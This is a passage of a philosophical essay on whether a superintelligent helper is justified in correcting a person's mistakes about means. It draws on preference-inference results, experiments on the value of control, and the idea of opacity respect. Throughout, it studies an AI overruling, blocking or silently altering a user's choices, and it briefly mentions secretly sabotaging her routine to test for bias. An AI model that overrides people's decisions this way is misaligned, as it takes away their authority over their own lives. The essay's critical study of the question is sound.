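If the harm of overruling is below 1, the helper should correct everything. If it is between 1 and 5, the helper should leave B alone and correct only C, as the minimum-stakes rule requires. Above about 1.5, a helper that corrects every mistake does more harm than a blindly obedient one, even though each correction gives Nora a better policy. Someone who accepts the expansion argument therefore has to assume that the harm of overruling is very low, not just lower for means than for ends.

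Overruling should carry a penalty, and the helper should gain nothing for overruling as such. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a helper on a guide dog, which refuses an order to step into traffic. The helper loses a point for refusing a harmless order and gains one for refusing a harmful order. This mostly works, but it makes what the paper calls "safety traps" attractive to the helper. In these situations, the person can no longer reach her goal, but the helper keeps gaining points by blocking harmful orders.

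Experiments give some idea of how much people might lose when someone else decides for them. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, had people choose when to delegate a decision, and later measured how much they valued the resulting gambles apart from who had made the decision. When people were indifferent between deciding and delegating, the gamble from delegating was worth 16.7% more on average than the gamble from deciding. In Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), *The Control Premium*, the average participant would give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

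If the values of Nora's policies are sums of money, these figures put correcting B close to the point where it stops being worthwhile. She gives up 10% by choosing B over A, which is within the range Owens and colleagues found. On Bartling and colleagues' figure, a policy chosen for her would have to be worth about 10.5 to make up for losing her own choice of B, but A is worth only 10. Correcting C would still be well worth it.

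Neither experiment involved a helper that overrules people after they have chosen, so the figures are only a rough guide. Bartling and colleagues also found that people valued the right to decide more when the other person's interests were closer to their own, so a superintelligent helper's benevolence might not make losing control easier to accept. People also valued the right more when the stakes were higher. If being overruled is also worse when the stakes are higher, a fixed threshold of two units is too crude, and the helper should compare the gain with the value of the whole decision.

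People seem to want control over AI helpers too. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with help from an AI that bargained better than humans do. When asked which kind of help they preferred, 44% chose an AI that made recommendations and 19% chose one that acted for them, although only the second kind significantly raised the groups' total gains. Some may have distrusted the AI or misjudged its skill, so the result doesn't show that they valued control for its own sake.

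A fixed penalty doesn't capture learning very well. If practice made Nora's choices less random, lowering β from 2 to 1, her average loss from choosing alone would fall from 0.60 to 0.29. But a helper that corrects every mistake already prevents the whole loss, so her improvement matters only if the helper might one day be absent, or if Nora cares about being able to choose well.

Milli and colleagues also assume that she already knows what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption and studies people who learn what they like by trying things, while the helper sees only what they try. It shows that the people who would do best alone are not always the ones who do best with help, because the helper can learn more about what a person has enjoyed from some ways of choosing than from others. A choice that looks like a mistake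 may therefore be useful to both of them.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, propose a helper that tries to increase people's ability to control their surroundings rather than infer their goals. Such a helper might make all three of Nora's insurance policies easy to compare and to leave. It would have little reason to switch her from B to A, or to stop her from choosing C as long as she could change her mind later.

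## Whether a superintelligence could tell a mistake from an unusual aim

The helpers in the formal models could learn what a person wants because their designers had specified how people err, which was at random and seldom by much. A superintelligence dealing with Nora would have no such guarantee about her errors, so it would have to work out both what she wants and where she goes wrong from the same evidence.

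Suppose Nora has swapped her bad training plan for a gentler one that includes an easy run every Friday evening. She adds the run to her calendar each Sunday but always skips it. There are at least three ordinary explanations for this.

| Explanation | What she wants on Friday | What goes wrong | What a means paternalist should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values rest | A free evening, with the run there in case she feels like it | Nothing | Leave her alone |
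| She is weak-willed | The run | She gives in to tiredness and regrets it | Help her keep to the plan |
| She has a false belief | To do well in her long run on Saturday | She wrongly thinks an easy run the day before will ruin it | Tell her the truth |

Watching her for fifty Fridays should not change the odds the machine gives each explanation, because each one predicts that she will skip the run.

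### A reward function and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that the problem is more general than Nora's Fridays. It describes a person in two parts. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person values it. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's good sense, biases and weaknesses. The result is a policy π = p(R), which specifies what the person does in every situation.

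An observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π perfectly, so a lack of data is not the problem. Such an observer could predict what Nora would do in any situation, including those that never arise.

Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is that p can be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

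The theorem implies that any values fit any behaviour, provided the person makes the right mistakes in pursuing them. Nora might long to run on Fridays, hate running, or care only about stamps, and in each case some planner would make her skip the run. Conversely, if a planner can produce a given policy, then some reward function makes it do so, which follows directly from what "can produce" means.

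Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but the theorem matters because it means behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. To rule one out, an observer also has to know something about the planner.

Three extreme explanations fit everything Nora does:

- **Indifferent.** She wants nothing, so R is 0 everywhere, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- **Perfectly greedy.** R is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for everything else, and her planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
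- **Perfectly anti-greedy.** R is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

If Nora is indifferent, no correction can help or harm her. If she is perfectly greedy, she never makes a mistake. If she is perfectly anti-greedy, everything she does is a mistake. A machine that believed this would correct all 200 of her daily choices while claiming that it was only serving her own ends. Nobody would believe any of these accounts of Nora, but her behaviour doesn't provide the grounds for rejecting them.

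### How badly a helper could do

Suppose a helper acts for Nora without knowing R. Its regret is the value, by her reward function, of the best policy it could have followed minus the value of the policy h that it did follow:

Reg(h, R) = V*(R) − V(h, R).

Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on this regret from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have for any reward function:

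max over R of Reg(h, R) ≥ ½ × max over h′ and R of Reg(h′, R).

The half comes from pairing each reward function R with its negative, −R. The worst policy for R is the best for −R, so the helper's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for R. At least one of the two regrets must be half that gap or more.

Suppose the Friday run is worth 1 to Nora and resting is worth −1, or the other way round. A helper that always makes her run loses either nothing or 2 compared with the better choice. If it tosses a coin each week, it loses 1 on average in both cases, and no method can guarantee a smaller average loss.

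This is a worst case, and a helper with sensible assumptions about people would usually do much better. The bound shows only that a helper with no assumptions has no safe option, not even leaving Nora alone.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. One might hope that a superintelligence could reject the extreme explanations in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has four steps:

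1. Any pair of planner and reward function that explains Nora's behaviour also gives a program for that behaviour, which is to run the planner on the reward function. This adds only a short instruction, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A programmer who already has a program for her behaviour can turn it into any of the three extreme explanations with a few more instructions, such as "reward whatever she does".
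3. The extreme explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. Every explanation also has a mirror image, in which the reward function has the opposite sign and the planner reverses it again. The mirror image produces the same behaviour and is about equally complex, but the person in it wants the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove all this for any programming language that can express the extra instructions briefly. They also sketch a proof that the results still hold if one counts a program's running time as well as its length.

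They conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than the extreme ones. Their argument is informal. A reasonable explanation would have to include the exact strength of each bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. Despite centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple method for inferring values from behaviour.

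These arguments make it likely that a reasonable explanation would be long. But the shortest program for Nora's behaviour would be long too, and the arguments don't show which is longer. If her brain contains something like goals and planning, the shortest description of what she does may well include them.

The mirror image does not depend on the conjecture, but it is a less serious problem than it sounds. A standard way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program. If reversing the signs takes ten bits, the mirror image is about a thousand times less likely than the original. That would be good enough in practice, although a detail of a programming language would be an odd reason to conclude that Nora likes running. The greedy explanation is harder to dismiss this way, since it may be no longer than the reasonable one. So the proofs give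 good reason not to rely on simplicity alone as a guide to people's values, though they don't show that it is useless.

Theorem 1 creates a difficulty for means paternalism whatever one thinks about simplicity, because nobody can identify a mistake about means without a view about the person's ends. Even a machine that correctly predicted every step Nora will ever take would have to assume something about what people value, or about how they err, before it could call any of those steps a mistake.

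The assumption also affects how insulting a correction is. Suppose the machine mistakes Nora's love of quiet evenings for weakness of will and turns off her television on Fridays. It is then overriding one of her ends while believing it is correcting her means.

### Looking inside, and testing

The theorem covers only behaviour, so the next step is to look at what produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger, and she decides to call. She may want his money and think that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and infer from his confidence that she will. In this hand, the two aims are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence.

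That works only if one knows which parts of the program represent the cards and which represent Bob. To read Nora's brain, a superintelligence would likewise have to know which states are beliefs, which are wishes and which are passing impulses. It might become very good at this, and could then find out whether she thinks about Saturday's run when she decides to stay in. This is probably the best hope of settling the matter by evidence. But someone still has to decide which states count as what Nora wants, and where her ends are vague, her brain may contain no answer.

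Economists have long faced a related problem. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, even the behaviour of someone who plans perfectly does not reveal her rewards, beliefs and patience together. In a model with seven situations (the days of the week) and two options (running and resting), they count 106 unknown numbers, and behaviour supplies only 7 numbers from which to infer them.

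Economists fill the gap with assumptions. A common one is that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which would rule out a false belief as the reason for Nora's Fridays without any investigation. In other cases, researchers assume they know the rewards. Professional tennis players, for example, want to win their service games, so their choice of serve is evidence of what they believe about their chances. This approach is harder to apply to Nora because there is no agreed measure of success for her Friday evenings.

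Rawat and Rust also describe a proof that one can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by observing her in two sufficiently different environments. The machine could wait for a week when Nora's long run moves to Sunday. If she then runs on Friday, the false belief looks more likely and a fondness for free Fridays looks less likely. But this assumes that she plans the same way in both weeks. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem can remain after any number of such comparisons, because π already includes what she would do in every environment.

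Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a person who keeps choosing between options and learns from the results, which she may misperceive. Let μ be the chance that an option really works, u the chance that she sees a success as a success, and v the chance that she sees a failure as a success. They prove that she behaves exactly like an unbiased person for whom the option works with probability

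ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

Suppose Nora's stretching routine helps on 40% of days, but she takes half of its failures for successes and never misses a success. She will then think it works on ν = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 of days, and will stick to it like an unbiased runner whose routine works 70% of the time. In simulations, an observer that saw both people's actions and the real results could tell who was biased, but one that saw only the actions did no better than chance. A superintelligence would often know how well the routine works, so this result limits it less than Theorem 1 does.

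Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can detect confirmation bias by making an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while a biased one explains the failures away. With simulated users, the test separated the two types well after 16 rounds if the observer controlled the choices, and after 27 if it did not. The test can fail completely for biases that don't depend on what the person already believes. Biechy and colleagues think real systems should never fabricate outcomes. A means paternalist has a further reason to agree, because a machine that secretly spoiled Nora's routine to find out whether she needed correcting would be acting paternalistically before it knew she had made a mistake.

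A machine that corrects people also changes the evidence about them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that after manipulative adverts, a system may conclude from people's purchases that they really like the product. If the machine got Nora to run on Fridays, her new habit would not show whether it had helped her or overridden her. Armstrong and Mindermann can define overriding only by first assuming a reward function. Even then, a machine that fails to make an irrational person rational counts as overriding them, because the model has no neutral starting point. They admit that their definition does not yet capture self-determination.

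### Assumptions that people share

People constantly judge one another's aims and errors, and they often agree. Theorem 1 applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation alone. Plausible examples are that people generally dislike pain and that regret is a sign of a mistake.

Such assumptions can greatly change what the machine concludes from the same evidence. Suppose it thinks Nora's three explanations equally likely, and then sees her pack her running kit on Friday morning. If it assumes that someone weak-willed would do this 80% of the time, and that she would do it only 10% of the time under either other explanation, it should become 80% confident that she is weak-willed. But perhaps people who value rest also like to keep their options open, and pack their kit just as often as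 weak-willed people do. The machine should then think it equally likely that she values rest and that she is weak-willed, at 47% each.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an early attempt to build such assumptions into a computer model. The model infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together from the routes simulated people take to restaurants. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The model allows for people who discount the future hyperbolically, whether or not they foresee their own temptation, as Beth does.

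In one test, a person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. A model that did not allow for this bias concluded that the person preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human subjects also thought so. This shows that people look beyond what someone chooses most often. The result is weaker evidence that people agree about each other's errors, since the subjects split almost evenly.

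People's explanations also depended on what they already knew. Subjects who had seen Alice go to the café before and knew she was well informed thought temptation best explained her detour. Other subjects, who had neither piece of information, more often suggested that she didn't know about a closer doughnut shop or preferred the one she chose. These three explanations are roughly the same as those for Nora's Fridays.

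More recent models account for other limits and circumstances. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some irrational behaviour by imperfect memory and infers a person's hidden limits from her actions, but assumes the observer knows how her environment works. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), a model could explain how people infer each other's goals in everyday social situations only if it represented the relationships between those involved. A machine that did not know that Nora's sister often phones on Friday evenings might miss the most important fact. Each model makes some mistakes easier to recognise, but its designers still decide which kinds it can find.

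A system that learns from human writing might acquire people's assumptions without anyone listing them. Novels, advice columns and arguments are full of judgements about who wanted what and who was being foolish. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a method in which a language model suggests what a person might prefer and the system then checks which suggestions best explain the person's actions. This probably rules out the extreme explanations, because hardly anyone writes about people who always do what they least want. But human writing also contains people's disagreements about what is rational and their habit of treating patience and caution as everybody's goals.

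### Systems that already infer motives

Some current systems infer motives from ordinary computer use. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that takes screenshots over several days, describes what the user did, and looks for patterns and tensions among the descriptions. The system turns these into statements about the user's motives, then compares the statements across days to find motives that last.

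Nine participants rated statements from the system and from an earlier one that mostly records facts, on a scale from −3 to 3. The new system's statements scored 1.17 for revealing something important about who the participants were, and the earlier system's scored −0.37. The new statements scored 1.30 for accuracy and the earlier ones 1.72, a difference that could be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues then had an AI agent use the inferred motives to suggest ways to help 12 other people with their tasks. On a scale from 1 to 7, its suggestions scored 4.60 for addressing people's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for those of an agent that knew only about the task. Both agents' suggestions scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

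These results are promising, but the groups were small. The participants were also judging statements about their own motives, and people can recognise themselves in a plausible story that isn't true. One participant said that a therapist would have needed several sessions to reach the system's conclusion about her. Her comment suggests that the system had real insight, but it also shows how much authority a statement about someone's motives can have.

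The system's most important error for means paternalism was to treat one of a participant's ends as a failure to pursue another. It flagged the time he spent cooking with friends as a problem because he could have spent it on research. He agreed that the two activities competed for his time but not that this was bad, although the system's statement did make him wonder whether he cooked too much. Zhao and colleagues mention the risk of paternalism here and recommend asking users for their own view.

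### Asking her

Asking is the most natural way to find out why Nora skips her Friday run. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) includes a proof that supports asking. Suppose two possible worlds leave exactly the same record of a person's past, but the person prefers different actions in each. Any method that uses only the record will be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds, however long the record is. A reliable statement of what the person wants can distinguish the two worlds.

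It is hard to tell whether Nora's own account is reliable. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, what she says is just more behaviour, so any reward function still fits it. Zhao and colleagues note that people often struggle to explain their needs and motives even when asked. If Nora answers "I need the rest", she may be describing what she values, excusing a lapse, or reporting her false belief about Saturday.

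The machine could learn more by asking Nora whether she would still skip the run if it made no difference to Saturday, and whether she would like help keeping to her plan. To learn from her answers, it has to assume that she is honest and knows her own mind fairly well. People assume this about each other every day, and it is a much weaker assumption than a complete theory of what people value. It would probably be enough to explain Nora's Fridays. But she cannot answer questions about every choice she makes, so for most of them the machine would have to rely on what it assumes about her.

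## Whether many small corrections add up to a large insult

Even a superintelligence that always distinguished Nora's mistakes from her unusual aims would find about 119 mistakes a day to correct, or about ten thousand in twelve weeks. If Cholbi is right that correcting someone's means is only slightly insulting, the total insult could still become large in three ways. The small insults could add up. The message could change from "you are wrong about this" to "you are not competent to run your life". Or Nora's power of satisfaction, her ability to pursue her own ends, could weaken because she hardly uses it any more.

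### Adding up small insults

The objection that small insults simply add up is weaker than it sounds, because the benefits add up too. If each correction does Nora more good than the insult does her harm, then ten thousand such corrections also do her more good than harm.

Small insults do add up if the machine ignores each one because it is small. Suppose a correction bothers Nora about as much as losing 50 cents. One day the machine makes 119 corrections, of which 100 save her 10 cents each and 19 save her €5 each. She saves €105, and the insults offset €59.50 of that, which leaves her €45.50 ahead. But the 100 small corrections did her €40 more harm than good. She would have been €85.50 ahead if the machine had made only the other 19, so the good total doesn't justify the small corrections.

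Cholbi's ranking compares interferences with a single end, without measuring how much worse one is than another. We therefore can't use it to work out how many hidden phone calls would be as bad as one campaign of censorship, and perhaps no number would be.

Adding up the insults also assumes that each correction insults as much as the one before. Hanna's point about seatbelt laws suggests that people get used to corrections, which would make the total smaller. But if a colleague points out fifteen typing errors in a morning, the fifteenth correction may offend more than the first, probably because by then it seems to be about the person who made the errors rather than the typing.

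### From one mistake to a whole life

A paternalist has to believe that their judgement is better than the other person's on the matter at hand, but Cholbi remarks that this belief "need not be global". Someone may think she has better judgement than a friend about money but not about food, and so interfere only with his finances. This restriction helps to keep ordinary paternalism mild. If Nora's uncle keeps meddling with her savings, he implies that she is bad with money, but he leaves her training, cooking and friendships alone, which suggests that he thinks she manages those well enough.

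Universal correction removes the restriction. The machine thinks it knows better than Nora about her savings, her training, her insurance and her toothpaste. Each judgement is local, but together they cover her whole life, leaving nothing that the machine trusts her to handle. Cholbi adds that to judge whether people are trustworthy is to judge their character, because what we entrust to them depends on who we think they are. Nora could reasonably conclude that the machine has formed an opinion of her and not just of her individual choices. The machine also couldn't appeal to the background of respect that allows the spouse in Cornell's example to hide the biscuits, because it corrects Nora in everything else as well.

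Still, being worse than a superintelligence at everything does not make Nora incompetent. Cholbi points out that someone who is merely competent with money can be paternalistic towards a beginner, and that a financial expert could be paternalistic towards both. A chess champion could improve many of a good club player's moves, but the club player still plays well. The machine could truthfully tell Nora that she runs her life well by human standards and that it can improve 119 of her choices today.

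But suppose the champion reaches over and changes the club player's move whenever there is a better one. The club player may be competent, but she is no longer really playing. In Cholbi's view, people who refrain from paternalism treat another person's will as authoritative simply because it is hers. A friend who says nothing about the shoes gives Nora that authority, at least over shoes, but a machine that lets her choice stand only when it is the best one does not. Similarly, the ideal helper in Milli and colleagues' model eventually "obeyed" only the orders it would have carried out anyway.

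So the message changes as corrections multiply, though not quite as the slogan suggests. Correcting all of Nora's mistakes need not imply that she is incompetent, but overriding her decisions to do so implies that her decisions about means never count. This could insult her even if she agreed with every correction. Advice she is free to ignore has a much weaker implication, since she still makes the decision.

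### Losing practice

The classic argument that people lose abilities they don't use comes from *On Liberty*. Mill writes that people exercise their judgement "only in making a choice", and that mental powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He raises three objections to following custom for its own sake. The custom may rest on narrow or misunderstood experience, it may not suit the person, and even if it is good and suits them, following it this way gives them no practice in working out what is best. A superintelligence could avoid the first two problems, because its corrections would be well founded and would fit the individual, but it could still deprive people of practice.

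Mill accepts that a person could be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without using these abilities, but he asks what such a person would be worth as a human being. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, grow corn, fight battles and even say prayers, and thinks exchanging the people of his own day for them would be a considerable loss. A means paternalist could answer that nobody is replacing Nora, and that she is living better than before. But Mill also says that people use their abilities in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves, and his list of abilities includes the foresight and self-control that make up much of the power of satisfaction. Although one correction hardly reduces how much Nora decides for herself, 119 a day might reduce it a great deal.

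Mill's comparison with muscles is not evidence, and it suggests a limit to his argument, since a runner can take the lift and stay fit. Nora could probably leave her toothpaste and insurance to the machine without becoming a worse judge of other things, as long as she still made some difficult choices herself. Corrections can also teach, as when a piano teacher corrects every wrong note and the pupil improves. But the teacher wants the pupil to manage alone one day, and a machine that will always be there has less reason to care whether Nora could.

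Losing an ability is a harm but not necessarily an insult. It becomes part of the insult if the machine knows its help is weakening Nora's judgement and continues because it doesn't think her judgement is worth preserving.

Some people also value the freedom to fail for reasons that have little to do with skill. Glod, in *Why It’s Ok to Make Bad Choices*, argues that some people may want, and deserve, the freedom to make truly bad choices, because only then can they act responsibly. Someone like this loses little from the first few corrections, since she can still fail in many other ways, but she loses much more when the machine prevents her last remaining failures. Her loss from ten thousand corrections could therefore be more than ten thousand times her loss from the first.

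Cohen describes a stronger version of this view, on which benefits that a person hasn't consented to should not count at all when others decide what they may do to her. But that would rule out the first correction as firmly as any later one, so it isn't an argument about how corrections add up. It is also hard to believe that the damage to Nora's knee doesn't matter at all.

It is more plausible that people need to fail at some things. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare include Glod's definition of individuality as the ability to develop one's unique talents and learn from one's mistakes "as needed". Nora may need to make some mistakes in her running to become the runner she wants to be, but she has little need to pay another overdraft fee.

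### Whether means are marginal to who someone is

Cholbi's identity argument assumes that finding the means to a settled end is much the same problem for everyone with the same resources. Even if this is true of each choice, it doesn't follow that a person's means, taken together, are marginal to their identity.

Suppose Nora and Ravi earn the same, and both want to save for a house, stay healthy and see their friends. Nora saves money by cooking large, cheap stews, and her friends come round to eat them. Ravi saves money by cycling everywhere, and sees his friends on long rides. If their ends and resources are the same, Cholbi's premise implies that the best means are the same too. After ten thousand corrections, they might live in almost the same way. The machine would never have interfered with their ends, but it would have removed much of what made their lives different.

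A means paternalist could reply that if Nora loves making stews, cooking is one of her ends, and a machine that knew her would leave it alone. But people often come to love a way of doing things only after years of doing it for some other reason. Nora started making stews because she was short of money. If the machine had moved her to a cheaper meal plan in the first week, it would not have frustrated any end she had at the time.

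People also learn what they want by pursuing their ends badly. Ines takes up watercolours to paint accurate pictures of birds as presents, but her colours keep running into each other. After several months of spoiled paintings, she realises that she likes the runs more than the birds, and she starts painting storms instead. A machine that had corrected her brushwork from the beginning would have given her good pictures of birds, but she might never have found out that she preferred something else. Mill says that society needs "experiments of living", which show people in practice what different ways of life are worth. Ines's bad paintings were an unwitting experiment of this kind.

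This is a problem for Cholbi's claim that each of the three powers sets the task for the next. Ines's case suggests that later powers can also affect earlier ones, because her failures at satisfying one end led her to recognise another. Someone who interfered only with her power of satisfaction could therefore have affected all three.

Most petty mistakes teach people nothing about their ends, so the objection isn't a reason to leave every mistake uncorrected. But even a superintelligence might struggle to decide which ones to leave alone. It might predict that Ines will love painting storms if it lets her fail and will be content painting birds if it helps her. It can't work out from her present ends which future to prefer.

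In defending respect for people who choose badly, Cholbi himself writes that when we respect something, we locate its value in its "integrity or wholeness", not in its individual manifestations. This suggests that we should judge a machine's corrections partly by their effect on a person's agency as a whole, not only one by one.

### Opacity respect

Cholbi uses the idea of opacity respect to explain why even accurate mistrust can insult. The idea comes from Carter, who wanted to explain how people can be equals when some of them reason much better than others. Carter's answer is that everyone above a certain minimum level of ability counts as an equal, and that respecting people means not looking behind the exterior they present. We can't always help noticing that one person is more sensible than another, but Carter thinks such differences should not be among our reasons for treating people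 as we do. Cholbi compares this to the way a judge has to set aside hearsay.

A superintelligence that assesses every choice doesn't necessarily violate opacity respect, because assessing a choice is different from assessing a person's abilities. To see that Nora is paying too much for her shoes, the machine only has to know what she wants and what other shops charge, but to predict that she will spend her savings when she is excited, it has to assess her self-control. It can't always separate these tasks, though, because it often needs a view about how Nora makes mistakes before it can tell a mistake from an unusual aim.

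The machine therefore can't avoid seeing Nora's weaknesses, but it could refuse to act on them. Before each correction, it could ask whether it would do the same for any competent adult in her position. It would tell Nora that the training plan is harmful, as it would tell anyone with a weak knee. It would not press the point harder because she is gullible, or delay her payment for concert tickets because she is impulsive. This rule would allow most corrections of ignorance but few of bias or weak will.

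Bennett (2018), in *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, defends a stricter requirement while discussing compulsory drug treatment to stop serious repeat offenders from committing more crimes. He doesn't think people should seek or feign ignorance of one another, but he thinks that relating as equals sometimes means not acknowledging what we see or could see. On this view, we violate the requirement by investigating what would change someone's behaviour for the better, even before we use what we learn.

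Bennett applies the argument only to criminal justice but presumes that it extends further if it is valid. If it covered Nora's case, a machine would wrong her by working out which tone of voice would make her drop the training plan, even before it spoke. That seems too strict a rule for single corrections, since a tactful friend also thinks about how to put things. The argument is more convincing as an objection to a machine that continually studies how to change everything Nora does.

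People assess one another's abilities when they hire a builder or mark an exam, and a rule against this would be absurd. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, responds by distinguishing two versions of his view. In the "state only" version, only the state owes citizens opacity respect. In the "twofold" version, individuals owe it too, but only for people's basic capacities as agents, while the state must also disregard certain non-basic capacities. A superintelligence that a government ran for all its citizens would presumably owe them opacity respect on both versions. If Nora's machine were a private assistant, it might owe her less.

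People who had lost too much practice could also lose the protection of opacity respect. Cholbi says that below Carter's minimum, respecting someone's rational agency gives way to promoting or restoring it, sometimes by means that would otherwise be objectionably paternalistic. If constant correction brought Nora below the minimum, the machine could claim more freedom to interfere. But it would have to aim to restore her judgement, and it could hardly do that without letting her make more of her own choices.

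### General laws and personal corrections

Turner argues that state paternalism has an advantage over paternalism between individuals because general laws don't single anyone out. Quong thinks a friend's paternalism is easier to justify than the state's, because a friend who acts on detailed knowledge of a person shows a respect that the state can't show through a blunt law.

Turner's best example against Quong involves free tickets to a nature park. In the first version, a stranger posts a ticket through your door with a letter saying that people in general don't appreciate nature, and that she is leaving tickets at random around the neighbourhood. You might find this odd, but you probably wouldn't be offended. In the second, the anonymous writer says she has noticed that you and several other acquaintances don't appreciate nature, and includes enough detail to prove that she knows you.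 The second letter is based on much better information, but Turner finds it far more objectionable.

Turner explains the difference partly by what a legislature assumes when it passes a general law. A legislature that requires seatbelts thinks that some people drive carelessly, but it doesn't judge any particular driver. The law changes everyone's surroundings, so it feels less like something one person does to another. It also leaves people free to choose whom they reveal their weaknesses to. Turner thinks this freedom is what makes opacity valuable, and doubts Carter's claim that respect requires people not to evaluate one another.

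A machine that corrected people individually would lose most of these advantages. Nora can obey a seatbelt law and suppose it is meant for other drivers, but when the machine changes her insurance, she knows the correction is about her. Keeping the corrections private would protect her social status, but she would still have to face the machine's opinion of her. She accepts that kind of exposure to friends because friendship gives her something in return, including knowledge of their weaknesses.

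Another part of Turner's argument suggests that correction by a superintelligence may be less insulting than correction by a person. Quong objects that paternalists set themselves up as having better judgement or willpower than the people they interfere with. Turner replies that this comparison matters only between people who could be social equals, and that it makes no sense to compare a citizen's willpower with that of the state, which never has to resist a sugary drink. The same is true of a superintelligence. If it plans Nora's finances better than she does, she may feel no more humiliated than when a crane lifts more than she can. She might mind more if she had come to think of the machine as a friend. Turner also warns that the state loses its advantage if citizens suspect that the people who govern them look down on them. The machine would probably lose its advantage too if Nora suspected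 that the people who ran it looked down on her.

The machine could make its corrections less personal by changing Nora's surroundings. It could have every shop display the lowest local price for its shoes, and have the false claim about knees corrected wherever people read it. These changes would fix two of her mistakes without any judgement about her in particular. They would not help with the overdraft, which comes from the payment dates she chose.

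### Kindness, familiar software and spare time

One might reply that a true judgement, kindly conveyed, is not an insult. Turner partly supports this, since he denies that acting on a justified negative judgement is disrespectful in itself. If each correction contains no insult to Nora, adding up ten thousand of them produces none either. But Turner also thinks that other people's opinions can hurt us even when we know they are justified. The reply also doesn't show that Nora's decisions count for anything, because a machine can be truthful and kind while constantly overruling her, and its kindness doesn't give her any practice.

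Another reply is that people already accept constant correction. Spelling software may correct dozens of words in a morning's email, and navigation software may reroute a driver after every wrong turn, but hardly anyone feels insulted, and it doesn't seem that they should. This is good evidence that many corrections don't by themselves add up to a serious insult.

The comparison with spelling software does much less to answer the worry about the change in message. Spelling software corrects only spelling, while universal correction has no such limit. Someone who can't spell "accommodation" can still think she is a good judge of most things. People have also usually chosen to use the software and can reject its suggestions. As for lost practice, many drivers find that they can't retrace a route they have followed on a screen, and most don't seem to mind. They may be right, but finding the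 way is one narrow skill, so their example doesn't show that people would be as content to lose the ability to manage their own affairs.

The most promising reply to the worry about practice is that freedom from petty errors would leave people more room to choose their ends. If the machine dealt with Nora's prices, payments and insurance, she would have more time to think about where to live and whether to keep running. Having a good accountant doesn't make someone less in charge of her life. Mill's harshest words are for people who let others choose their whole plan of life, which Nora would not be doing. On Cholbi's account, she would be using the powers that matter most to her identity.

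This reply works for chores, as long as the corrections don't take up the time they save. It fails for activities like Ines's painting, where people discover their ends by struggling with the means. The reply also partly answers the change in message, because a machine that left every choice of ends to Nora would show trust in her about the most important things. But she still could never pursue those ends in her own way if the machine knew a better one.

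None of these replies restores the limit that confines ordinary paternalism to particular parts of a person's life. The machine could restore it by leaving some parts of Nora's life alone, even when it sees her making mistakes there. If it never interfered with her cooking, for example, its corrections to her finances would again imply only that it knew better about money. Nora would sometimes waste food or ruin a stew. These are real losses, but the machine's restraint would not show any trust in her if it never allowed them.

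## Ways of correcting people, from advice to silent repair

Even if the machine left Nora's cooking alone, it would still have to decide how to correct her in the rest of her life. It could correct her mistaken training plan, for example, in at least six ways.

| Form of correction | What the machine does | What this implies about her judgement | Can she refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering when asked | Tells her the plan is bad for her knee, after she asks | Nothing that she didn't admit by asking | Yes |
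| Volunteering advice | Tells her without waiting for a question | She lacks a fact and may not discover it herself | Yes, though she can't avoid hearing it |
| Changing the default | Opens a gentler plan on her phone, with the old one a tap away | She will probably accept whatever appears first | Yes, if she notices |
| Imposing a delay | Makes her wait a day before each hard session | She decides too hastily | She can't refuse the wait, but she gets her way afterwards |
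| Blocking the choice | Stops her phone from opening the plan | Her decision doesn't count | No, but she can object or find the plan elsewhere |
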